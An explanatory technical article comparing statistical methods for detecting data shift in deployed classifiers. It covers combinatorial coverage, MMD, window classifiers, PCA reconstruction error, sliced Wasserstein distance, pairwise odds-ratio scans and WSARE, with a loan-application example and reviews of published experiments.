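Tᵗ is the set of all combinations of t attribute values that occur in dataset T, and Sᵗ is the corresponding set for S. The numerator counts the combinations that occur in T but not in S. If T is the new data and S the training data, the value is 0 when the training data contains every combination in the new data and 1 when it contains none of them.

Here is a small example:

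| Dataset | Region | Device | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | north | computer | 40 or over |
| Training | south | phone | under 40 |
| Training | south | computer | under 40 |
| New | north | phone | under 40 |
| New | south | computer | under 40 |

Every individual value in the new data also occurs in training, so SDCC¹ is 0. Training lacks two of the six different pairs of values in the new data (north with phone, and north with under 40), so SDCC² is 2/6, or 0.33. The measure depends on the direction of the comparison. The new data lack four of the eight pairs in training, so SDCC² in the other direction is 0.5.

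SDCC does not depend on how often a combination occurs. One northern phone application affects it as much as a thousand would, and a larger window will usually contain more rare combinations even if the distribution has not changed. A combination that occurs once in training also counts as covered. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that one example may be too few for a model to learn from, whereas in traditional software a single test is often enough to reveal a fault. In a pilot study on one dataset, they varied how evenly the training data covered the combinations. Uneven coverage sometimes reduced performance and sometimes improved it, and measures of feature importance did not predict which. Adding data did not always help.

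Developers can also check coverage before deployment. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes a two-step check for a dataset of simulated near-collisions between aircraft. Developers first check whether the data reflect the distribution of operating conditions, then whether they include the necessary combinations. The distribution check comes first because filling a gap in the distribution means adding data, which changes the mix of combinations and invalidates any earlier check of them. For the same reason, the lender would have to recalculate coverage whenever it retrained its classifier on new applications.

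### How well coverage anticipates errors

Cody and colleagues tested SDCC on handwritten digits. They trained a neural network on 9,000 upright images and tested it on 10,000 images at each of six rotations. They described each image by four attributes: the digit, whether the digit has a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its position on a map that a second neural network had learned from the images. An image counted as uncovered if at least one of its six pairs of attribute values did not occur in the upright images.

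| Rotation | Overall accuracy | New pairs missing from training | Training pairs missing from new images | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% | 21% | 9% |

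At every rotation, the network was much less accurate on uncovered images. But the share of pairs in the new images that were absent from training predicted overall accuracy poorly. It was 7 percent at both 15 and 75 degrees, though accuracy was 95 percent at 15 degrees and 20 percent at 75. Only the share of training pairs missing from the new images rose steadily as accuracy fell. That share measures the loss of familiar combinations and doesn't directly measure the arrival of unfamiliar ones.

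Covered images also accounted for about three-quarters of all errors at 45 degrees. The network was wrong on about half of the 8,317 covered images and on 82 percent of the 1,683 uncovered ones. A monitor that flagged only new combinations would have missed the errors on covered images.

The exact combination carried useful information. When Cody and colleagues also counted images as uncovered if they were in the same part of the map as an uncovered image, the accuracy gap at 45 degrees shrank from 31 to 16 points. At 75 and 90 degrees, the images counted as uncovered were slightly easier to classify than the others.

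The results depended heavily on the choice of attributes. In initial experiments without the map position, coverage did not correlate with error, because rotation hardly affects the darkness of an image or whether a digit has a loop. One of the four attributes was the correct digit, which would not be available in live use. A live monitor would have to use the predicted digit or leave that attribute out.

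Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, extended the evaluation to six public datasets, including wine, rice and breast-cancer data. They trained three types of classifier and separated the test rows each classified correctly from those it misclassified. For each group, they measured the share of training combinations that were missing. This share differed between the two groups in nearly every case, which they took as evidence that coverage can help anticipate errors.

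But the groups also differed in size, and Cody and Freeman describe no correction for this. One classifier was 92 percent accurate on the rice data, so it got roughly 700 test rows right and 60 wrong. A group of 60 rows will lack more of the training combinations than a group of 700, even if its rows are no more unusual. The groups showed almost no difference only for a classifier that was 48 percent accurate, and those groups were nearly the same size. The differences also tended to be larger for more accurate classifiers, as one would expect if group size were responsible. So the study is weak evidence that unusual combinations caused the errors.

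Cody and Freeman also tried transforming the features to move different classes further apart before measuring coverage. The best transformation increased the difference between the groups in 10 of 18 comparisons, did not change it significantly in five and reduced it in three, all on the rice data. They fitted the transformations on all the data, including the test labels, which a live monitor would not have.

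After finding a new combination, the lender still has to decide how to retrain. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* suggests using coverage to choose retraining examples that fill the gap. In the digit experiments, further training on uncovered images alone did not improve average accuracy, and mixing them into a random sample made training less efficient. Sampling more widely from the parts of the map where uncovered images occurred worked better.

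### When several attributes shift together

A real change may affect several attributes at once. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 100,000 image-classification models under single and combined shifts. It compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test datasets. Of these, 165 came from five collections with recorded attributes: two of computer-generated shapes, and one each of toys, faces and clothes. The other three contained natural shifts in wildlife photographs, satellite images and tumour slides.

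In the five collections, every combination of the chosen attributes was equally common in the test data, and the researchers changed the training data to create three kinds of shift. For a classifier that identifies shapes, these could be:

| Shift | Example in the training data | Does the distribution of colour alone change? |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Squares are red, ellipses yellow and hearts blue, apart from 1 percent of exceptions | No, if the shapes are equally common |
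| Low data drift | Very few shapes are red | Yes |
| Unseen data shift | No shapes are blue | Yes |

Each combination applied a different shift to each attribute. For instance, object colour might be correlated with shape while one background colour was missing from training. With three attributes to choose from, this gave 33 cases per collection.

On average, combined shifts reduced accuracy more than single ones, and three shifts reduced it more than two. But combined shifts were hardly worse than the hardest single shift. A spurious correlation alone was about as damaging as the same correlation with another shift added, and clearly more damaging than the other two shifts together. Jeon and colleagues based this comparison mainly on one dataset of shapes and one of faces, because the other datasets had too few images for training sets of equal size. The face classifiers were trained on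 only about 227 images in the main experiments, so the size of the effect may differ for models trained on more data.

Methods that helped with one kind of shift usually helped with the others. Training first on a large general image collection was especially effective. For one standard network, it raised average accuracy from 62 to 82 percent on the five collections and from 54 to 62 percent on the natural shifts.

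This test of robustness used a fixed training set and a fixed test set for each model. It had no sequence of windows and no alarm, so the results show which shifts damage a classifier but not which ones a monitor would detect.

The spurious correlation would be particularly hard to detect. A monitor that tracked object colour, background and size would show no change in any combination of the three, because the correlation that disappears is between colour and the label, shape. Comparing colour with the predicted shape might not help either. If the classifier relies entirely on colour, it will keep labelling red objects as squares, and the joint distribution of colour and prediction will stay the same as in training.

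## Testing all attributes at once

A chi-square test on every cell would compare the whole joint distribution, but ten attributes produce too many cells for windows of 1,000 applications, and income would first have to be divided into bins. Four other methods avoid counting cells. Each compares complete rows from the two windows and returns one number for how much they differ. The methods vary in which changes they tend to miss and in how much they help an operator identify the cause.

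### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures whether rows are more similar to others in their own window than to rows in the other window. A function called a kernel scores the similarity of two rows, x and y. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / γ²)

‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between the rows, with every attribute expressed as a number. Identical rows have a similarity of 1, and rows far apart have a similarity close to 0. The bandwidth γ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. Analysts often set it to the median distance between pairs of rows. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, point out that no theory explains when this is a good choice. The discrepancy is then:

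MMD² = average similarity within the reference window + average similarity within the current window − 2 × average similarity between the windows

In the earlier example, the phone share rose in the north and fell in the south while both marginals stayed at 50 percent. With each attribute coded as 0 or 1, the median distance between applications is 1. Two applications then have a similarity of 0.37 if they differ in one attribute and 0.14 if they differ in both. The average similarity is 0.468 within the reference window, 0.504 within the current window and 0.468 between the two windows, so MMD² is 0.036.

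To find out whether 0.036 is more than chance would produce, the lender can run a permutation test:

1. Compute MMD² for the two real windows.
2. Pool all the rows, shuffle them and deal them into two new windows of the original sizes.
3. Compute MMD² for the shuffled windows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times. The p-value is the share of all results, including the real one, that are at least as large as the real one.

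The test assumes that without a shift, any row could equally well have landed in either window. If applications arrive in batches from the same broker, that assumption fails and false alarms become more common.

With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two joint distributions are identical. Given enough data, it can therefore detect any change in dependence, including one among three attributes that leaves every pair unchanged. But it gives such changes little weight. Suppose all cells of ten yes/no attributes are equally common in the reference window, and a combination of s attributes then changes as in the earlier examples, with total variation distance V. If a is the similarity of two rows that differ in one attribute, then:

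MMD² = 4V² × ((1 − a)/2)ˢ × ((1 + a)/2)¹⁰⁻ˢ

At the median bandwidth, a is 0.82, so each attribute in the changed combination contributes a factor of 0.09 and each of the others a factor of 0.91. A change in a combination of two attributes therefore produces about a tenth of the MMD² of an equally large change in one attribute, and a change in a combination of three produces about a hundredth.

The result is a single p-value for the whole dataset. It doesn't identify the attributes or the rows responsible, so the operator has to look for the cause separately.

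MMD is also slow on large windows because it compares every pair of rows. Two windows of 1,000 rows contain about 2 million pairs, and two windows of 100,000 contain about 20 billion. Random Fourier features avoid the pairs. The program draws D random directions ω, computes cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x) for each row, and averages these values over each window. The average squared difference between the windows approximates the discrepancy:

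MMD² ≈ (1/D) Σ [(difference in average cosine)² + (difference in average sine)²]

Doubling the number of rows now only doubles the work. But the approximation adds its own error, and with few directions, a small change in dependence may barely affect any of the averages.

### A classifier that tells the windows apart

The lender can also label every reference row 0 and every current row 1, then train a second classifier to predict that label from the attributes. If both windows come from the same distribution, this window classifier can do no better than chance on new rows. Rabanser and colleagues trained theirs on half of the rows and used a binomial test on the other half to check whether its accuracy differed from 50 percent. NannyML repeats the training on different portions of the data and measures how well the classifier ranks current rows above reference rows in the held-out data.

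With windows of equal size, a classifier's best possible accuracy is (1 + V)/2. For region and device, V is 0.30, so a classifier could reach 65 percent by guessing "current" for northern phone applications and southern computer applications. On 1,000 held-out rows, chance alone would rarely give more than 53 percent.

Whether a classifier learns that rule depends on its type. Logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each attribute, would stay at 50 percent because neither region nor device is informative by itself. A decision tree can represent the rule, but most trees are built by choosing the single attribute that helps most at each step. A first split on region or device doesn't help, so the tree may never make the second split.

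NannyML's classifier, which builds many decision trees in sequence, detected the shift in the dataset where a correlation changes from +0.98 to −0.98. That is an extreme change, and each weekly chunk had about 2,000 rows. NannyML also removes duplicate rows before training, which could discard much of the information about how common each cell is if every attribute is categorical.

A window classifier gives an operator more information than a p-value, because it can rank the rows by how confidently it assigns them to the current window. Rabanser and colleagues found a shift this way between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Many of the most distinctive test images were sixes, and on inspection, the sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right.

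They also proposed labelling the most distinctive rows and checking the original model's accuracy on them, to judge whether a shift is harmful. In their experiments, this required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the rows. They acknowledge that it requires someone who can supply correct labels on demand. No one can do this for a loan that has just started.

### Reconstruction error

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the reference data vary most. Each direction, or component, is a weighted sum of the columns. Keeping only the first few components compresses the data, and reversing the calculation rebuilds an approximation of each row. If the relations between columns change in new data, the approximation usually gets worse.

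NannyML first fills in missing values, replaces each category with its frequency and scales every column to the same variance. It then keeps enough principal components to cover 65 percent of the variance, rebuilds each row from them and averages the distances between the original and rebuilt rows. It raises an alarm when this average is more than three standard deviations from its usual level in the reference data.

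In NannyML's dataset, the first component is in effect the sum of the first two features. It accounts for 66 percent of the variance, so PCA keeps only that component. When the two features are nearly equal, PCA can rebuild both from their sum. After the correlation changes sign, the sum is close to zero for every row, and so are both rebuilt features. The expected reconstruction error rises from about 0.8 to 1.5.

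This method would miss the shift in region and device entirely if the lender applied it to those two columns. They are unrelated in the reference window, so each component carries half of the variance and PCA must keep both to reach 65 percent. It then rebuilds every row perfectly, before and after the shift. More generally, a change confined to the components that PCA keeps does not affect the error. PCA also uses only correlations between pairs of columns. A change among three attributes that leaves the joint distribution of every pair unchanged does not alter the mean squared error. Another problem is that the frequency coding gives the same number to two categories that are exactly equally common.

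The error can rise or fall, so the alarm triggers on a change in either direction. Like MMD, the error is one number for the whole dataset and does not show which columns have changed.

### Sliced Wasserstein distance

For a single column, the Wasserstein distance is how far values would have to move, on average, to turn one window's distribution into the other's. If the windows are the same size, a program can compute it by sorting both and averaging the gaps between values of the same rank. The sliced version extends this to many columns. It draws random directions, uses each one to reduce every row to a weighted sum of its attributes, computes the one-column distance between the two windows' sums, and averages the distances.

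Projecting applications onto a direction that weights region and device equally amounts to counting how many of "north" and "phone" apply to each one. In the reference window, 25 percent of applications have neither, 50 percent have one and 25 percent have both. In the current window, the shares are 40, 20 and 40 percent. The distance between the two windows is 0.21 along this direction and zero along region or device alone.

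With many attributes, few random directions give much weight to the two that matter. Pullu and colleagues cite research showing that the method underestimates a shift confined to a few dimensions, and that this worsens quickly as the number of dimensions grows. A direction with a large gap is also hard to interpret, because it mixes all the attributes.

The distance has no built-in false-alarm rate. Pullu and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.05 and ran 60 comparisons of image samples with no shift between them. Depending on the sample size, 50 to 100 percent of the comparisons raised a false alarm. A permutation test could set a threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate, but it would require repeating the calculation for every shuffle of the data.

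### When only the correlation changes

*One or two things we know about concept drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) gives the clearest comparison of these methods. It uses two generated datasets in which each attribute keeps its own distribution and only the relation between two attributes changes. In one, the correlation between two attributes with bell-shaped distributions changes sign. In the other, points fill two overlapping squares, and the pattern rotates by 90 degrees. In a third dataset, included for contrast, the points shift along a diagonal, which changes the distributions of the individual attributes.

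By default, each row also had three attributes of pure noise, each stream had 750 rows, and the tests worked on chunks of 150 or 250 rows. Hinder and colleagues ran every setting 500 times and measured how well each test's scores separated chunks with a shift from chunks without one.

Attribute-by-attribute Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests and a window classifier that used a random forest both did little better than chance on the two datasets with fixed marginals. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that each split on one attribute at a time. The kernel-based tests, including MMD, did clearly better. Because the marginals were fixed and the data had no labels, these tests can only have responded to the relation between inputs.

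The results depended heavily on the choice of classifier. Of the four types that Hinder and colleagues compared, one that judges each row by its nearest neighbours did best on the correlation change and worst on the diagonal shift. Using all the attributes therefore doesn't guarantee that a lender's window classifier will find every kind of shift.

These datasets are small and artificial, as Hinder and colleagues acknowledge, so they show what each test can detect but not how often such shifts occur. Hinder and colleagues recommend combining attribute-by-attribute tests with a joint test unless correlation changes are unlikely or unimportant. Part B of the survey, also by Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), covers locating and explaining a shift, which they treat as separate from detecting it.

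### Why separate tests did well on images

Rabanser and colleagues, whose separate tests on raw pixels matched a joint test, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and also ran the tests on several compressed versions of the images. One version came from a neural network with random weights. Another consisted of the ten class probabilities from a classifier that had learned to recognise the images. The table shows the share of shifts detected:

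| Data compared | Test | 100 new images | 1,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Separate tests | 36% | 54% |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 28% | 55% |
| Random network | Separate tests | 33% | 56% |
| Random network | MMD | 43% | 61% |
| Class probabilities | Separate tests | 47% | 70% |
| Class probabilities | MMD | 35% | 50% |
| Images | Window classifier | 21% | 51% |

Separate tests on the class probabilities did best. But each probability depends on many pixels at once, so a change in how pixels combine can alter the distribution of a single probability. These tests are therefore a form of joint monitoring, even though each uses only one output. There were also only ten tests, so the Bonferroni threshold for each was 0.005, compared with about 0.00006 when testing each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

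An attacker makes adversarial images by changing pixels slightly to mislead a classifier, which leaves the distribution of each pixel almost unchanged. When Pullu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, separate tests on individual pixels detected none of these shifts, and MMD detected 7 percent. In the original study, separate tests on class probabilities detected 83 percent of the adversarial shifts across both image sets.

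The reproduction otherwise came close to the published results, with average differences of 3 to 5 percentage points for the three methods it checked. It also confirmed that neither type of test is always better on raw pixels. MMD detected 60 percent of the shifts that removed a class from MNIST, while separate tests detected at most 27 percent. But when noise affected half of the images, separate tests typically detected the shift with 200 or more images, while MMD still had not detected it with 1,000.

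The lender could apply the same idea by monitoring the distribution of its classifier's scores. That would catch a change in region and device if it altered that distribution. Rabanser and colleagues concede that a shift can leave every output distribution unchanged, because many different inputs can produce the same outputs. They think this is very unlikely unless someone designs the shift that way.

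### How unchanged attributes hide a shift

The weak results for MMD on raw pixels fit with research on kernel tests on data with many dimensions. Reddi and colleagues argue that earlier experiments made these tests look better than they are. In some of those experiments, each added attribute also differed between the two samples, so the total difference grew with the number of attributes.

For a fair comparison, they kept the Kullback-Leibler divergence constant, which measures how much evidence an average row provides about which distribution it came from. In one experiment, the two samples differed by one unit in one attribute, and all the other attributes were noise. The power of MMD fell as they added attributes, whatever bandwidth they chose. Power also fell in a related test for dependence within one sample, where they kept the number of correlated attributes fixed and added unrelated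 ones.

Reddi and colleagues point out that kernel tests can lose power as attributes are added, because the true value of MMD can shrink until even a small estimation error hides it. Those who expected the tests to cope with many dimensions often relied on a proof that the error in estimating MMD does not depend on the number of attributes. Reddi and colleagues accept this proof but note that it does not establish anything about power.

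The same thing happens to the lender. With 1,000 rows in each window and only region and device in the data, MMD² is about 40 times its standard deviation when nothing has shifted. Adding eight unrelated yes/no attributes lowers MMD² from 0.036 to 0.0014, about 4 times the standard deviation, and the test would still detect the shift. If the shift were half as large, MMD² would be about equal to the standard deviation, and the test would usually miss it. A chi-square test on the four combinations of region and device would give 46 for this smaller shift, far above the 7.8 needed for significance, but the lender would have to know which pair to test.

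Changes in correlation suffer the most. Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, studied energy distance, a close relative of MMD that uses distances between rows directly:

energy distance = 2 × average distance between windows − average distance within the reference window − average distance within the current window

Chakraborty and Zhang show that with very many attributes and a fixed number of rows, energy distance detects only differences in the attributes' averages and in the sum of their variances, so it misses a change in correlation alone. Their result concerns ordinary straight-line distance and does not automatically apply to a Gaussian kernel, but the factors of 0.09 and 0.91 in the formula for MMD² suggest a similar limitation. They also propose a different distance that can detect differences in the distributions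 of small sets of attributes.

These findings are compatible because the experiments involved different shifts and different numbers of attributes. Hinder and colleagues held the marginals fixed, so attribute-by-attribute tests had nothing to detect. Their default data had five attributes, and all the methods they tested, including the kernel tests, got much worse as they added noise attributes. Most of the image shifts did change the marginals, and MMD on raw pixels involved hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

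### The Trendyol study

Pullu and colleagues also ran joint tests on the Trendyol table and on the five families of artificial streams in which only the labelling rule changes, 20 public streams in all. Apart from the single-attribute tests, every method received the inputs and the label together. The table shows recall, the percentage of shifts detected when comparing the first half of each stream with the second:

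| Test family | SEA | SINE | STAGGER | MIXED | Random Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel and projection tests | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on every column, including the label | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Single-attribute tests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The first row covers exact MMD, its random-feature version, sliced Wasserstein distance and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on random mixtures of columns. Perfect recall is less impressive for sliced Wasserstein distance because it used the same fixed threshold that produced many false alarms on images.

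The label's distribution could also change in these streams, and a test that includes the label might respond to that change alone. SINE and MIXED are the most informative families because column-by-column tests found no change in them, though the Bonferroni correction may have hidden a small change in the label column. Pullu and colleagues say that only separate runs with and without the label could show whether the test was responding only to the change in the label.

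The Trendyol experiment was much larger. Of the table's 158 single-valued numeric columns, 148 contained only zeros. The tests used the other ten and an artificial label. At first, the label was positive for any collection of products that looked similar to the item the collection was based on. The labelling rule then shifted partly towards one based on similar text. This shift was sudden, gradual, incremental or recurring. Each type had a strong version, which flipped 5.2 to 10.3 percent of all labels, and a weak version, which flipped 0.29 to 0.57 percent.

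Pullu and colleagues divided the 137.5 million rows into 50 buckets and compared each with a fixed reference sample. Averaged over all eight versions, the results were:

| Test | True positives | False positives | Median seconds per bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on every column | 100% | 100% | 0.07 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on random mixtures | 100% | 100% | 0.63 |
| MMD with random features | 40.2% | 3.2% | 2.68 |
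| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 48.2% | 10.0% | 5.50 |
| Exact MMD | 100% | 98.4% | 36.2 |

The methods were timed on different amounts of data. The random-feature version and sliced Wasserstein distance ran on a cluster of machines and used all of the roughly 2.75 million rows in a bucket. Exact MMD took 36.2 seconds with subsamples of 3,000 rows.

On the strong shifts, MMD with random features detected 80.4 percent of the affected buckets, with 3.2 percent false positives. Sliced Wasserstein distance detected 82.7 percent, with about 10 percent false positives. On the weak shifts, MMD detected nothing, and sliced Wasserstein distance raised alarms about as often as it did without a shift. The experiment included no shifts of intermediate size, so it does not show how large a shift must be for either method to detect it.

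The false-positive rate of 3.2 percent is also uncertain. In most versions it represents one alarm in 29 unaffected buckets, which is compatible with a true rate from 0.6 to 17 percent. Pullu and colleagues set the threshold using unaffected buckets from one of the same versions, so they measured the rate partly on the data they had used to set the threshold. The one alarm came from an unusual bucket, whose collections were 19 percent larger than average and whose similarity scores were 11 to 13 percent lower. It counts as false only because the researchers had not changed any labels there.

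Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on every column raised an alarm on every bucket because of two identifier columns. One identifies the item a collection is based on and has about 5.9 million distinct values. The other identifies the owner and has about 183,000. The test used the first 10,000 rows of the reference table and the first 20,000 of each bucket, and these samples contained different ranges of identifiers. The identifier columns produced a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic of about 0.20 whether or not the labels had changed. Pullu and colleagues have not determined whether the large number of values or the sampling caused the alarms. They suggest removing such columns or drawing both samples in the same way.

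They suspect that exact MMD failed because its bandwidth varied between buckets. But exact MMD also used the identifier columns and the same initial rows, so it may simply have detected the same difference.

The experiment is weak evidence for joint monitoring of inputs. The first labelling rule labels 22 percent of rows positive and the second labels 45 percent, so the strong shifts changed the label's distribution. Pullu and colleagues report a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic of about 0.06 for the label column. With 10,000 and 20,000 rows, that difference is far larger than chance would produce. A test on the label column alone would probably have detected the strong shifts, and it would have shown the operator which column had changed.

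## Scanning pairs of attributes step by step

When a test on all ten attributes raises an alarm, the lender still has to find out which attributes changed. A pairwise scan compares the two windows one pair of attributes at a time, so the lender can trace each alarm to two attributes and a small table of cells. But the scan misses any change that appears only in combinations of three or more attributes.

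### The procedure

The scan has seven steps:

1. Choose the attributes. Ten attributes make 45 pairs. Identifiers such as application numbers should stay out, because almost every value in the current window is new.
2. Divide numeric attributes into bins. The bin edges should come from the reference window and stay fixed. If the lender recalculated them for each window so that every bin held a fifth of the rows, a general rise in income would disappear.
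3. For every pair, count the rows in each cell in both windows.
4. Compute a distance between the two tables, such as the total variation distance.
5. Shuffle the window labels among the rows, keep each row intact, and repeat steps 3 and 4. After about 1,000 shuffles, the lender knows how large a distance chance produces for each pair.
6. Rank the pairs by how far their real distance exceeds what chance produces.
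7. Inspect the cells of the top-ranked pairs to see which combinations became more or less common.

The shuffles matter because chance alone produces larger distances for some pairs than for others. With 1,000 rows in each window and no shift, the distance averages about 0.03 for two unrelated yes/no attributes with even shares, and about 0.09 for two unrelated attributes with five equal bins each. A distance of 0.09 would therefore be strong evidence of a shift for region and device, but unremarkable for two five-bin attributes.

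The lender can put the pairs on one scale by converting each distance to a score, the number of standard deviations it lies above that pair's shuffled average. It then records the highest score from each shuffle and raises an alarm only if a pair's score in the real data exceeds 95 percent of those highest scores. This limits the chance of any false alarm across all 45 pairs to about 5 percent per run.

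### Heat maps of pairwise distances

Webb and colleagues display the distances as a heat map. Each attribute has a row and a column, and the colour of each square shows the distance for that pair of attributes. The diagonal shows each attribute on its own.

In the map for their satellite images of French farmland, the near-infrared band had the strongest colour on the diagonal, because the chlorophyll in growing crops reflects near-infrared light. The vegetation and water indices also stood out, because they were pale on the diagonal but dark in most pairs.

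A second map showed how much the relation between the attributes and land use had changed. The change was small for single attributes but reached 0.34 for some pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The lender could draw such a map only after learning who had repaid.

These maps show raw distances, with no threshold for separating real shifts from chance variation. Webb and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can look through every pair when a dataset has very many attributes.

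### Measuring distance or dependence

A pair's raw distance is never smaller than the distance for either attribute alone, so it rises whenever either attribute changes. If the phone share rises by 10 points, all nine pairs that include the device attribute have a distance of at least 0.10. The scan then repeats the same single-attribute alarm nine times, which may make a real change in how two attributes combine hard to spot.

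The alternative is a statistic that responds only to the relation between the two attributes. For two yes/no attributes, this is the odds ratio:

odds ratio = (north-phone × south-computer) / (north-computer × south-phone)

An odds ratio of 1 means that northern and southern applicants are equally likely to use phones. The ratio stays the same if the lender receives twice as many northern applications with the same mix of devices. To compare two windows, the lender takes the difference between the logarithms of the two odds ratios and divides it by its standard error:

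z = (ln OR_current − ln OR_reference) / √(sum of 1/count over all eight cells)

In the running example, with 1,000 rows in each window, the reference cells hold 250 rows each, so the odds ratio is 1. The current cells hold 400, 100, 100 and 400, so the odds ratio is 400 × 400 / (100 × 100) = 16. The logarithms of the two odds ratios differ by 2.77, with a standard error of 0.20, which gives a z of about 13.7. If the relation between region and device had not changed, z would rarely be above 2 or below −2. The separate tests on region and on device both give exactly zero.

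The table compares this shift with two earlier examples. In one, the northern share and the phone share both rise from 50 to 80 percent and remain independent. In the other, an advertising campaign triples the number of young coastal applicants.

| Shift | Distance for each attribute alone | Distance for the pair | Odds ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region and device, marginals fixed | 0 and 0 | 0.30 | 1 to 16 | 13.7 |
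| Region and device, still independent | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.39 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| Young coastal applicants | 0.035 and 0.031 | 0.038 | 1 to 3 | 3.4 |

Ranking by raw distance puts the pair whose relation never changed first and the campaign last. The campaign's distance is 0.038, compared with about 0.023 from chance alone. Its z of 3.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0008, which is still significant after a Bonferroni correction for 45 pairs.

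The odds ratio cannot replace single-attribute tests. In the second row of the table, the north-phone cell grows from 25 to 64 percent of applications. If the classifier is wrong on 30 percent of applications in that cell and 5 percent of the rest, its overall error rate rises from 11.25 to 21 percent, but z stays at zero. The tests on region and device would both detect this shift.

The smallest cell count dominates the standard error, and an empty cell makes the odds ratio zero, infinite or undefined. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to every count.

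For two continuous attributes, the lender can compare correlations. Fisher's transformation, artanh, makes the standard error depend only on the number of rows:

z = (artanh r_current − artanh r_reference) / √(1/(n − 3) + 1/(m − 3))

Here n and m are the numbers of rows in the two windows. If the correlation between income and requested amount falls from 0.5 to 0.4, with 1,000 rows in each window, z is about −2.8 and the p-value is 0.005. This is significant for a single test but not after a correction for 45 pairs. The formula assumes roughly bell-shaped data, so shuffling gives a safer threshold for skewed attributes such as income.

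Correlation also depends more than the odds ratio does on how each attribute is distributed on its own. If the lender stopped accepting applications from people on low incomes, the narrower range of incomes would usually reduce the correlation, even if people at each remaining income requested the same amounts as before. Correlation can also miss a curved relation, such as one in which the poorest and richest applicants both request large loans.

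For attributes with several categories, a log-linear model separates the parts of the change. It describes the logarithm of each cell's expected count as a sum of terms:

ln(expected count) = overall level + A + B + W + A×B + A×W + B×W + A×B×W

A and B are the two attributes and W is the window. The A×W and B×W terms allow each attribute's own distribution to change between windows, and the A×B term describes the relation between the attributes that both windows share. Only the A×B×W term allows that relation to change between windows. The lender fits the model without this term and uses a chi-square test to check whether the observed counts differ from the fitted ones.

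In the running example, the fitted counts are 325, 175, 175 and 325 in both windows, and χ² is 198. The earlier test on the four cells gave the same value because the marginals did not change. That test covered three independent changes, two of them in the marginals, so its χ² threshold was 7.8. The dependence test covers only the remaining one, so its threshold is 3.8. For two attributes with five categories each, the dependence test covers 16 independent changes, while a comparison of all 25 cells covers 24.

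### An early scan for disease outbreaks

Epidemiologists face a delay like the lender's. Laboratory reports can take days or weeks, so hospitals may watch symptoms before anyone has a diagnosis. In *What's Strange About Recent Events (WSARE)*, Wong, Moore and colleagues (2005) describe an algorithm for this, which they first published in 2002. It compares one day's emergency-department records with a baseline and looks for the group of patients whose share has changed most.

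WSARE defines a group by a rule such as "gender = male and home = north-west". By default, a rule has at most two attribute values. The search works as follows:

1. For every single attribute value, count the matching and non-matching records today and in the baseline, and test the two-by-two table with a chi-square test or, for small counts, Fisher's exact test.
2. Keep the value with the lowest p-value, and try adding each other value to it.
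3. Accept the best two-value rule only if each value makes a significant difference given the other. Otherwise, keep the single value.

In one example, 6 of today's 46 patients live in the north-west, compared with 496 of 10,000 in the baseline. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.026.

That value would be misleading on its own, because the best of many rules will often look significant by chance. WSARE therefore shuffles the dates among today's records and the baseline records 1,000 times, and repeats the whole search after each shuffle. The corrected p-value is the share of shuffles whose best rule scores better than the best rule from the real data.

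Wong and colleagues compared this with a Bonferroni correction. The results were almost identical on simulated patient data, where the search ran only about 50 tests a day, but the Bonferroni version raised many more false alarms on artificial data with 100 related attributes. Wong and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms to dependence between attributes, but dependence alone does not invalidate a Bonferroni correction when the list of tests is fixed in advance. A more likely reason is that WSARE chooses which two-value rules to test after seeing the results for single values, so a correction that counts only the tests it ran is too lenient.

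The step-by-step search is also poorly suited to marginal-preserving shifts, because when no single attribute has changed, chance decides which value the search keeps in step 2. With the lender's ten attributes, it would probably start from the wrong one and never reach northern phone applications. Testing every pair avoids this problem. In the outbreak simulations, an exhaustive search took 30 times as long to run and detected outbreaks no sooner. But each simulated outbreak affected one region and caused respiratory symptoms, so it probably changed single attributes too.

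The three versions of WSARE differ only in their baseline:

| Version | Baseline |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | Records from 35, 42, 49 and 56 days earlier, so that the weekday matches and a recent outbreak is not included |
| 2.5 | All earlier records with the same season, weekday, weather and flu level as today |
| 3.0 | 10,000 artificial records for today's conditions, drawn from a statistical model (a Bayesian network) of all earlier records |

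For the main experiment, Wong and colleagues simulated a city with nine regions, 30 to 50 health records a day and one anthrax release in the second year. They used 100 such datasets and excluded releases that never caused more than eight reported cases in a day. The simulator was meant to produce noisy data and was not a realistic model of an epidemic.

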